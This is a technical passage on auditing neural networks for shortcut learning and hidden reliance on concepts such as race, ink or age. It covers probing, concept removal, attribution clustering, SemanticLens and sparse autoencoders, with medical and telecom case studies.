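*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee et al., 2022) found that networks can predict patients' recorded race from medical images, including chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski et al., 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity even from vital signs alone.

These results show that the images contain information about race, since a network can be trained to predict it from them, but they don't show that a diagnostic model uses it. A network trained to detect disease might discard the information, or encode it without using it. An auditor would have to probe the diagnostic network itself to test whether it discards the information.

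A probe may be able to predict a patient's race from a layer only because race is correlated with disease. Suppose 30% of patients in one racial group have a disease, compared with 10% in another, and a network diagnoses every patient correctly without using race. Its yes-or-no diagnosis alone would still predict a patient's group with an AUC of 0.60, because a positive result is more common in the first group. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUC would fall to 0.5, the level of chance. An auditor should therefore compare patients with the same diagnosis, and ideally the same age and scanner, before concluding that the network encodes race separately from disease.

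*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* studied models that predict age, sex and race from heart ultrasound videos. The models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and that performance did not carry over well to other institutions. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups. The study did not test whether diagnostic models use race, which would require changing or removing the information about race inside a diagnostic network and measuring the effect on its diagnoses.

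## Testing whether decisions depend on encoded information

To test whether a diagnosis depends on information that a layer encodes, an auditor changes that information in the layer, runs the later layers and compares the new output with the old one. Under the melanoma requirement sheet, removing information about ink may change the probability $p$ by at most 0.02.

### Removing one direction

Let $z$ be a layer's activations for one lesion and $v$ a concept direction of length 1. The auditor removes the concept by subtracting the part of $z$ that lies along $v$:

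$$z' = z - v\,(v \cdot z).$$

Take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ as the direction for ink and $z = (2, 1)$ as the lesion. Then $v \cdot z = 2$, and

$$z' = (2, 1) - 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6),$$

which has no component along $v$. If the network's output is $0.8z_1$, it falls from 1.6 to 0.64, so this network relies on the ink direction. If the output is $0.8z_1 - 0.6z_2$, it is 1.0 both before and after, because those weights are perpendicular to $v$.

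### Removing everything a linear classifier can read

Removing one direction rarely removes all the information about a feature. If ink raises two activations equally but the second is noisier, a probe will rely mostly on the first. After the auditor removes the direction that probe used, a new probe can still detect ink from the second activation. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the removal in *Null It Out*. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, removes the directions it used, trains another on what is left, and stops when no linear classifier does better than guessing. They used 35 rounds to remove gender associations from vectors that represent English words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

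*LEACE* (2023) replaces the rounds with a single formula. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers gain nothing from the activations, as measured by a convex loss such as cross-entropy, exactly when the average activations are the same for every value of the concept. For a yes-or-no concept such as ink, let $\delta$ be the average for inked lesions minus the average for clean ones, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. The formula then becomes

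$$z' = z - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The fraction estimates how far the lesion is towards the inked group, and the subtraction moves it back by that amount, so both group averages end up at $\mu$. LEACE changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, of all the linear edits (with a constant allowed) that achieve this. If the activations are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the formula reduces to $z - v(v \cdot z)$. *MidSteer* (2026) proves a matching result for the removal step used in steering generative models.

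### Swapping activations between two inputs

Instead of removing the information, an auditor can replace it with the value from another input. The auditor runs the network on a second lesion, records its activations $z_B$, and copies only the component along $v$ into the first:

$$z' = z + v\,(v \cdot z_B - v \cdot z).$$

If the second lesion is clean, with $v \cdot z_B = 0.5$, the first lesion's activations change from $(2, 1)$ to $(1.1, -0.2)$, and the output $0.8z_1$ falls from 1.6 to 0.88. The new ink value comes from a real photograph, so the later layers have probably received similar values in training. An auditor can also swap whole activations, but that changes everything else they encode too.

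Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removal with substituting a different value. They edited the language model BERT's activations for sentences like "the boy with the keys locks the door", where the verb must agree with "boy" and not "keys". Separate probes then measured two things. Completeness, $C$, is high if the probe for the subject's number gives the intended reading, and selectivity, $S$, is high if the reading for the other noun hardly changes. Reliability is

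$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S},$$

so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite perfect selectivity. Substitution was more reliable than removal in every layer, though no method was reliable in all of them. Canby and colleagues calculated the new values from trained probes, so their result supports substitution in general more than swaps between inputs. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies similar scores to newer substitution methods on a larger model, Llama-3-8B.

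### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed each property from the last layer's activations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. The word was visible in the input, so the unaltered model was right about 94% of the time. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

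| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
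| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy for a property did not predict how much removing that property reduced word accuracy. The rank correlation was close to zero, although with only six properties, a correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The results for individual properties are better evidence. A probe for phrase starts was 85% accurate, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, yet removing that information did not reduce word accuracy.

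The result for grammatical role is much weaker, because the removal took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and random removal did nearly as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test for the first three properties. With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three. With LEACE, which removed at most 45 directions, random removal left word accuracy at about 94% for all three. Removing the 45 parts of speech reduced accuracy to 71.0%, the grammatical roles to 86.8% and the 12 parts of speech to 90.2%. BERT appears to use all three properties, but far less than the 2020 figures suggest, and grammatical role is no longer the most important.

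As a second control, both teams gave the removed labels back to the model and retrained its final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop. After LEACE, accuracy recovered to nearly 97% for all three properties.

### Varying how strongly a medical model encodes age

Age is a legitimate risk factor for many diseases, so removing it completely from a medical model may be the wrong test. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) instead vary how strongly a model encodes age and check whether the model's errors become more or less equal across ages.

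Their main example detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest radiographs. They added a second output that predicts the patient's age and multiplied its training gradient by an adjustable factor. A positive factor makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative one makes them encode it less. With 25 factors and five random seeds each, they trained 125 models. For each model they measured

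- age encoding, as the average error in years of a linear model that predicts age from the last layer before the output
- unfairness, as a coefficient $s$ for how fast the model's error rates change with age. Over $t$ years the rates change by a factor of about $e^{st}$, so $s = 0.02$ means a change of about 22% per decade.

If the model uses age as a shortcut, unfairness should fall as the age error rises, which gives a negative correlation. The team tested this on the original data and on two altered versions, one with a larger age gap between patients with and without effusion and one with no gap.

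| Training data | Age gap between the groups | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 3 years | −0.22 ($p = 0.02$) |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.67 ($p < 0.001$) |
| Balanced | None | 0.12 (not significant) |

Among models that encoded age about equally well (with an age error of 8.5 to 9.5 years), error rates changed by 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data, but by 1.6% after training on the balanced data. A probe for age therefore could not have distinguished the fair models from the unfair ones.

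Brown and colleagues also tested a skin-condition classifier that was less sensitive to acne in older patients. The classifier encoded age, and patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, but the correlation of −0.18 was not significant ($p = 0.07$). They conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main cause of the lower sensitivity. This conclusion is fragile because the correlation is nearly as large as the −0.22 they count as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

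The method tests a training procedure, not one finished model, so an auditor needs the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model many times. Retraining can also produce a better model. For detecting an enlarged heart, models that encoded race more strongly were less fair, and some retrained models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

### Auditing a model against telecom standards

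Mobile phone standards suit an audit of internal features because many of their clauses set conditions on measured numbers, which a program can check without an expert's judgement. In *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026) audited a language model that answers questions about recorded 4G signalling. They took most of their requirements from specifications by 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards.

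One clause defines the A3 event, which lets the network consider a handover, meaning that it passes a phone from its current cell to a neighbouring one. The condition is

$$N > S + H + O,$$

where $N$ and $S$ are the signal strengths of the neighbouring and current cells after any adjustments specific to each cell. $H$ is a margin that stops a brief fluctuation from triggering a handover, and $O$ is a further offset. If $H$ is 1 decibel and $O$ is 2, a neighbour that is 4 decibels stronger meets the condition and one that is 2 decibels stronger doesn't. A short program, called a detector, returns true or false for any set of measurements. The team built detectors for 15 concepts, including bands of signal strength, the A3 event and handover.

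Researchers adapted a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 500 signalling tasks, which raised its accuracy on 1,000 held-out tasks from 10.0% to 59.2%. They trained a sparse autoencoder on another 3,500 tasks. This second network represents activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary.

To match features to concepts, the team recorded how strongly each feature activated when a concept's detector returned true and when it returned false. They then used a statistical test, corrected for multiple comparisons, to select the features that differed. In the first layer, 151 features, about half of those active, matched at least one concept. Together they covered 12 of the 15 concepts, and the other three describe where the network is deployed. Matched features were just as common in models that could not do the tasks. Their share ranged from 45% to 52% across eight models, two of which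 answered fewer than a tenth of the questions correctly. A match, like a high probe score, is therefore not evidence that a model's decisions depend on the concept.

The team removed all the matched features from the last layer by projecting out their directions. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 4.2%, compared with a fall to 46.8% when they removed the same number of random features. They then removed only the 58 features matched to handover. Accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on 200 tasks that involved a handover, and by 8.5 points on 200 other tasks. Removing 58 random features changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either group. In a different model, Gemma-2-2B, the same test also reduced accuracy about ten times as much on handover tasks as on the others.

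The handover result is strong evidence of reliance because the damage was specific. The comparison for all matched features is less conclusive because the team selected those features partly for their strong activation, so removing them may change the activations more than removing random features does. A stricter control would use random features that change the activations by the same amount. The results also come from a single training run of a model that got two-fifths of its answers wrong.

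**Checking single decisions.** Once a model has passed the removal tests, Jiang and colleagues propose to check each of its decisions while it runs. The detectors determine which conditions hold, and the auditor looks up whether the matching features are active. If the A3 condition holds, there are three cases:

| A3 features | Decision | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Hand over | Consistent with the rule |
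| Inactive | Either | Shortcut |
| Active | Do not hand over | Routing failure |

The operator could use the verdicts to raise an alert when the share of flagged decisions grows, or to block each flagged decision and use the fixed 3GPP procedure instead. The team has not measured how often either fault occurs on live traffic or how often a flagged decision is wrong.

The check is incomplete because a feature can be active without affecting the decision. An attacker who knows which features the audit covers could keep them active while the decision depends on something else. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the removal test on a sample of recent traffic. If a particular decision is in doubt, an auditor could also rerun it with those features removed and see whether the result changes.

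A melanoma version could use an ABCD score above 5.45 as a detector, with dermatologists supplying the four measurements. But this version would label a referral a shortcut whenever the matching features were inactive, even if the network had recognised the melanoma from a valid sign outside the score. The requirement sheet's rule for unlisted concepts calls for an investigation in such cases instead of a block.

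### When removal changes too much

Later layers may fail after a removal because they have never received such activations, even if they did not need the missing information. This probably happened in *LEACE*, which removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models and measured how many bits the models then needed to predict each byte of text. For the largest Pythia model, the number rose from 0.62 to 3.20, compared with 0.63 after random removal. A predictor that uses only token frequencies needs 2.66. Missing information alone cannot make a model worse than that, so some of the increase must have come from later layers mishandling the edited activations.

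Removing a feature may change a model's answers only because it produces unusual activations. Comparing the result with random removal doesn't rule this out, since random removal may produce less unusual activations. Swapping in values from real inputs reduces the problem, as does setting a component to its average instead of zero. The auditor should also read the wrong answers. If a model without its handover features answers as though no handover had occurred, that is evidence that it relied on those features, whereas unusable text would suggest general damage.

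Removing a concept can also remove valid information correlated with it. At the training hospital in the earlier example, inked lesions are usually melanomas, so pigment is irregular in 86% of inked lesions and 14% of clean ones. A network that encodes only pigment therefore has different average activations for the two groups. LEACE would remove that difference, and the network would fail the ink limit even though it never detected ink. To prevent this, the auditor can fit the removal on photographs in which ink is equally common among melanomas and benign lesions. The average pigment is then the same with and without ink, so LEACE does not remove it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes another remedy, SPLINCE, which removes the concept but preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label.

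### When removal changes too little

Networks can carry the same information in more than one place, so removing one copy may change nothing. In the earlier attribution example, either of two signs was enough to keep the output at 1. A small effect from removing information at one layer or component is therefore not enough to show that a network meets the limit on reliance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which would explain why removing them from the last layer did not hurt its performance.

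The remedy is to remove the concept from every layer, but editing one layer changes the input to every later layer. *LEACE* therefore fits and applies the removal at the first layer, recomputes the second layer from the edited activations, fits a new removal there, and continues through the last layer. This tests whether the network relies on the concept anywhere, but it doesn't show which part uses it.

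A removal can also have too little effect because it leaves nonlinear traces, like the gender information that survived INLP, which the nonlinear layers of an audited model might use. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Shielded Representations* (2023) partly addresses this problem with a removal method that uses a nonlinear probe.

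Canby and colleagues reply that a model trained to exploit the traces is too strict a standard, since an audit only concerns what the existing network already does. This is fair when only a weighted sum follows the edited layer, as with the melanoma network's last 64 activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that even there, the guarantee covers averages but not rankings. If the weighted sum is 1, 1, 1 and −3 for four inked lesions and 0 for every clean one, both groups average 0, but a randomly chosen inked lesion still scores higher than a clean one 75% of the time. For earlier layers, the auditor should train a nonlinear probe on the edited activations. If the probe still detects ink, a small change in the network's output is inconclusive.

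### Several causal accounts of one network

Some audits also test whether a network follows a particular procedure, such as comparing two signal strengths and then applying a margin. Researchers match each intermediate step of the procedure to part of the network, replace the step's value and the matching activations with those from another input, and count how often the procedure and the network still give the same output.

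Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this test can accept many incompatible accounts. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to report whether two yes-or-no inputs differ. A simple test for an asymmetric lesion computes the same function by reporting whether one half of the lesion is dark and the other pale. One procedure for this checks that at least one half is dark and that they aren't both dark. Another checks for "left dark, right pale" and for "left pale, right dark", and accepts either. The team tried two candidate procedures, and 159 pairings of a procedure with parts of the network passed every swap, including some for each procedure.

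Méloux and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, for parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85, each with an average of more than 500 consistent logical interpretations. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network had to learn several functions at once. They acknowledge that these networks are far smaller than any medical classifier, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

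Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about the translation between a network's activations and the steps of a procedure. If the translation can be any nonlinear function, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every procedure that gives the same outputs. In one experiment, they found translations that passed 100% of the swap tests for language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all, because the translation itself performed the computation that the tests were meant to find in the network. Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids this result, but the test can then miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly.

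These objections apply less to a limit on reliance, which concerns only whether the output changes when the auditor changes the information about ink. Many internal procedures could produce the same result, and the auditor doesn't have to determine which one the model uses. The telecom audit likewise supports the claim that the model's answers depend on the 58 handover features, but it doesn't establish that the model adds the margin and the offset as the A3 clause prescribes. An auditor making that stronger claim should choose the type of translation before the test and run the same test on an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy also passes, the result is not evidence about what the trained network learned.

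## Searching a network for information nobody listed

A probe or removal test for ink gives no information about cues the auditor never thought to test, such as a ruler, a plaster or a skin tint. The melanoma requirement sheet calls for investigating such unlisted cues, but an auditor has to find them first. Search methods sort everything that contributed to the model's decisions into groups, which people or a second model then name.

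### Clustering attribution maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed attribution maps by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the network's output and works backwards. Each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

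$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

If a neuron with relevance 6 received a contribution of 2 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

The researchers compared two classifiers, both good at recognising horses, on a standard set of 9,963 photographs. The maps for one, a deep network, highlighted the horse and rider. The maps for the other, an older design based on statistical summaries of image patches, mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag giving their source. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's "horse" score but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The paper's title refers to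 Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions.

Inspecting maps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated most of the work in a method called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a map for each image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Build a graph that links similar maps, and divide it into groups by spectral clustering.
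4. Choose the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph. If they run 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and then 0.6, the jump after the fourth suggests four well-separated groups.
5. Show people examples from each group.

The horse maps fell into four groups: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag on a portrait-format picture, and a tag on a landscape-format one. SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the team had missed when inspecting maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded the edges of the photographs. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

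The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps position by position. In melanoma photographs, a ruler that always lies along the edge might form a clear group, while hair, which can cross any part of the picture, might be spread across many groups. People also have to identify what the highlighted region contains.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many foundation models learn their representations without class labels, and a shortcut in a model's representation can affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, began with PubMedCLIP, which learned from radiology images and their captions. They used its representation to train a COVID-19 classifier on NIH radiographs, all negative for the disease, and a second collection with both positive and negative images.

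The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 88.6%. On the second collection alone it was 75.2%, and the classifier diagnosed 40% of the negative images as positive. This false-positive rate is imprecise because the test set had only 25 negative images from that collection, but the classifier made no errors on the NIH images.

To look for the cause in the representation itself, the team explained why it treats two images as similar. With $\Phi_k(x)$ for the $k$-th number in the representation of image $x$, the similarity is

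$$y = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x').$$

A method called BiLRP applies LRP to each of these numbers and multiplies the results for the two images:

$$B_{ij} = \sum_k R_i\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\,R_j\big(\Phi_k(x')\big).$$

$B_{ij}$ measures how much part $i$ of the first image and part $j$ of the second jointly contribute to the similarity between the two images. In the pairs of COVID-19 radiographs shown, the similarity came from written annotations on both images. The method detected this without a list of suspected cues or a record of where each image came from.

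General image models had similar faults. BiLRP showed that CLIP's representation matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. In pictures of fish, three models trained without labels responded to the people holding the fish or standing nearby, and hardly at all to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then measured how much less accurate classifiers built on these representations became when such cues no longer helped.

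| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The network trained with labels also lost two points on fish with people, so those pictures may be harder. CLIP lost only slightly more, but Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points. The team attributes these differences mainly to the training methods. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and words or faces in a picture help with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is enough for that.

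Anomaly detectors, which learn only from normal examples, can have the same problem. One detector in the study flagged manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph's pixels with those of defect-free products. LRP attributed part of the detector's scores to fine detail in the background. When the team switched to a better resizing method that smooths away such detail, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every detector it studied used shortcuts in at least some cases.

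### SemanticLens: labelling every neuron

SemanticLens uses a vision-language model instead of a person to name the highlighted regions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which covers every neuron in a layer. According to Fraunhofer HHI, where the work was done, a journal published the paper in August 2025. The figures reported here come from the January preprint.

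**Collect examples.** For each neuron $k$, the auditor finds the images that activate it most, usually 30, and crops each to the region that caused the activation. The auditor locates this region with a version of LRP that traces relevance through individual neurons. The cropped images form the set $E_k$.

**Embed them.** A vision-language model $F$, such as CLIP, converts each crop into a vector, and the auditor takes the average:

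$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x).$$

**Compare with the two lists.** The same model converts phrases such as "blue-white veil" and "ruler" into vectors. If $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\vartheta_0$ is the vector for an empty phrase, the neuron's alignment with the list of valid concepts is

$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v \in \text{valid}}\ \big[s(v, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k)\big],$$

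and its alignment with the forbidden list, $a_k^{\text{spur}}$, has the same form. Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.30 to "ruler", 0.19 to its closest valid concept and 0.20 to the empty phrase. Its forbidden alignment is 0.10 and its valid alignment is −0.01, so the auditor labels it a ruler neuron. A neuron that matches neither list is unexpected, and someone should look at its images.

The relevance method also scores how much each neuron contributed to a given class. If a neuron that encodes rulers has no relevance to melanoma, the diagnosis does not rely on that neuron. These scores come from an attribution method, so they need the same confirmation as an attribution map.

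### What SemanticLens found in ImageNet models

For the class "ox", some relevant neurons in a standard ImageNet network matched no phrase on the first list. Dreyer and colleagues looked at the images for these neurons and found palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, who often appear with oxen in the training pictures. They added these cues to the forbidden list and tested them with generated pictures that contained no ox.

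When the generated pictures contained only one of a person, a cart or a palm tree, the network's "ox" score still separated them from real oxen almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.98. When all three appeared together, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five best guesses for more than half the pictures.

The team then audited 26 further classes, and each had at least one relevant neuron that did not match a valid concept. Snow was relevant to "shovel", for example, and a child to "screwdriver". The result depends on the lists of valid concepts, which have about 15 phrases each. A neuron can fall outside a list because it responds to a valid property that nobody wrote down, or because the vision-language model misread its images. The lists also treat backgrounds inconsistently. "Running through snow" counts as valid for a red fox and "open water view" for a pier. The audit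 is good evidence that this network commonly relies on context, but it cannot support an exact count of faulty neurons.

### The melanoma audit and repair

Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to a VGG-16 network (an older convolutional design) trained on a public set of dermoscopic images to distinguish melanoma from other skin lesions. They examined all 512 neurons in the layer before the output, using 20 images per neuron and a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions.

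Their valid concepts followed the ABCDE rule, with additions from dermoscopy such as irregular streaks. A single unscaled picture cannot reliably show diameter (D) or evolution (E), so for these they used phrases such as "large lesion" and "crusty surface". They also listed signs of benign lesions and other skin diseases. The forbidden list included hair, plasters, rulers, ink, dark image corners and red skin.

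| Concept | Team's list | Role in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-white veil, irregular streaks | Valid | Signs of melanoma |
| Regular border | Valid | Sign of a benign lesion |
| Red skin | Forbidden | Strongly relevant to "not melanoma" |
| Blue plaster | Forbidden | Strongly relevant to "not melanoma" |
| Measurement scale | Forbidden | Slightly more relevant to melanoma |

None of the test images with red skin or a plaster showed a melanoma. If the training images were similar, both cues would have predicted the label well.

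The team tried two repairs. For the first, they pruned the 40 neurons, out of 512, that had forbidden labels, and did no further training. For the second, they used the labelled neurons to find training images with these artefacts, deleted those images, and retrained the network on the rest, pasting artefacts onto them at random so that an artefact no longer predicted the diagnosis.

Both repairs raised accuracy on test images without artefacts, especially for melanomas, where reported accuracy rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. To test whether the shortcuts were gone, the team pasted rulers and plasters onto clean images. To imitate red skin, they blended every pixel with a fixed pink (70% original, 30% pink). The pruned network was only slightly less sensitive to the artefacts than the original, and adding the pink still reduced its accuracy on non-melanomas by more than 20 percentage points. Only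 retraining strongly reduced sensitivity to all three artefacts.

An auditor who checked only clean accuracy would have accepted the pruned network. Pruning may have failed because the remaining 472 neurons also carried information about redness, either as a second copy or mixed with valid concepts. SemanticLens labels a neuron by its strongest responses, so it could miss a weaker response to redness.

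The network has only two classes, so lower accuracy on non-melanomas means that the pink tint made it call more of them melanoma. This is also surprising, because the relevance scores had linked red skin to non-melanoma. One possible reason is that the tint also covers the lesion, and changing the lesion's colour could push the score towards melanoma. Tinting only the surrounding skin would separate the two effects.

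### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, which leaves it without a clear label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), like the one in the telecom audit, tries to separate them. It converts a layer's activations $a$ into features $h$, then reconstructs $a$ from them:

$$h = \max\{0,\ W_E a + b_E\}, \qquad \hat a = W_D h + b_D.$$

Training needs no concept labels. It minimises

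$$L = \lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i,$$

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Each column of $W_D$ is a direction in the layer's activation space, held at a fixed length so that the network cannot avoid the penalty by shrinking $h$.

In a layer with two activations, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) might have a dictionary of three directions, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The activations $(1.2, 1.6)$ equal 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty of $2.8\lambda$. They also equal twice the third direction, with a penalty of only $2\lambda$. Training therefore favours the single feature, which an auditor hopes corresponds to a single concept. Dreyer and colleagues note that SemanticLens can label SAE features in the same way as neurons.

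The penalty can also damage the dictionary. Every atypical pigment network is a pigment network, so if the SAE learned one feature for each concept, both would be active on an atypical lesion. The SAE reduces the penalty by learning one feature for atypical networks and another for all the rest, which is called feature absorption. An auditor who removed the feature that seemed to mean "pigment network" would then leave the feature for atypical networks in place.

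### Evidence for and against sparse autoencoders

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures, using two small language models. The SAEs did significantly better than the raw activations at isolating known concepts in a few numbers. SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on the other measures. In most designs, larger dictionaries made absorption worse. The exception was the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together and was only slightly affected.

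SAEs do less well against methods that use labels. Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared SAE features with ordinary probes. Chanin (2026) writes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that comparisons with supervised methods have cast doubt on the quality of SAEs. So an ordinary probe is the natural first choice if an auditor has labelled examples of ink.

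Three papers from 2026 question what the features and their scores mean. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions in which the encoder or decoder was frozen at random values. When probes used five features, the frozen versions scored only 3–8% lower. A feature that predicts a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a unit the network uses. Similarly, in the telecom audit, matched features were just as common in models that could not do the tasks.

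In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from known features to check an SAE's dictionary against those features. One SAE design improved its reconstruction of the activations without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a minimum test because each concept is a direction in the artificial data, which may not be true in a language model.

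Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, then audited six of its measures. He scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to show a real difference.

| Measure | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
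| Shortcut removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted damage to one concept, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two measures had worse problems than noise. The shortcut measure trains a probe on biased data, such as professions that always occur with one gender, then removes the features linked to the bias and checks whether the probe improves. This is close to what an auditor would want from an SAE. But when 500 features were removed, scores on both measures fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. On artificial data, the shortcut score was negatively correlated with true quality when many features were removed. Chanin recommends against using either measure. Karvonen and colleagues had cited both in favour of the Matryoshka design, though it also did well on other measures.

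These labelled tests all concern known concepts. An auditor would use an SAE mainly to find unknown ones, which an ordinary probe cannot do because it needs labels. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their labelled tests examine only a fraction of each dictionary. The poor results therefore don't rule out using SAEs to find candidate concepts, but each candidate needs a separate test of whether the network relies on it.

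### What remains unlabelled

An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the missing part $a - \hat a$ has no features to label. The auditor can test whether this part matters by feeding $\hat a$ to the later layers in place of $a$. If the melanoma probability changes from 0.8 to 0.6, the dictionary has lost information that the decision depends on.

Searches by neuron also leave gaps. Some neurons respond to several things or to an abstract pattern without a short name. Dreyer and colleagues measure how coherent a neuron's examples are by the average similarity between their vectors $v_i$:

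$$I_k = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} s(v_i, v_j).$$

If the value is low, the average vector $\vartheta_k$ may describe none of the images well. VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet had several neurons with more than one role. The melanoma VGG-16 may have been easier to label than most, because the team trained it with an extra penalty on activations, which makes neurons more specific.

A relevance cut-off can hide a cue that is spread across many neurons. In the ox audit, the team ignored neurons whose relevance never exceeded 2.8%. A cue carried by 50 neurons with 1% each would be missing from the results, although those neurons together could decide the network's answer. To be found, a cue must also occur in the searched images, so ink won't appear in any neuron's examples if none of the photographs contain it.

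The auditor should report unlabelled neurons' share of the relevance alongside the list of faults. If neurons with 30% of the relevance to melanoma match neither list, the auditor cannot conclude from the search that the model relies only on valid concepts.

### Errors in the labelling model

Errors by the vision-language model carry over into the audit. Suppose 40 of 512 neurons respond to forbidden cues, and the model recognises 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The auditor gets a list of 56 neurons, of which 32 are real faults and 24 are not. The other 8 faulty neurons are missed. Pruning the listed neurons would remove valid information and leave some of the shortcut in place.

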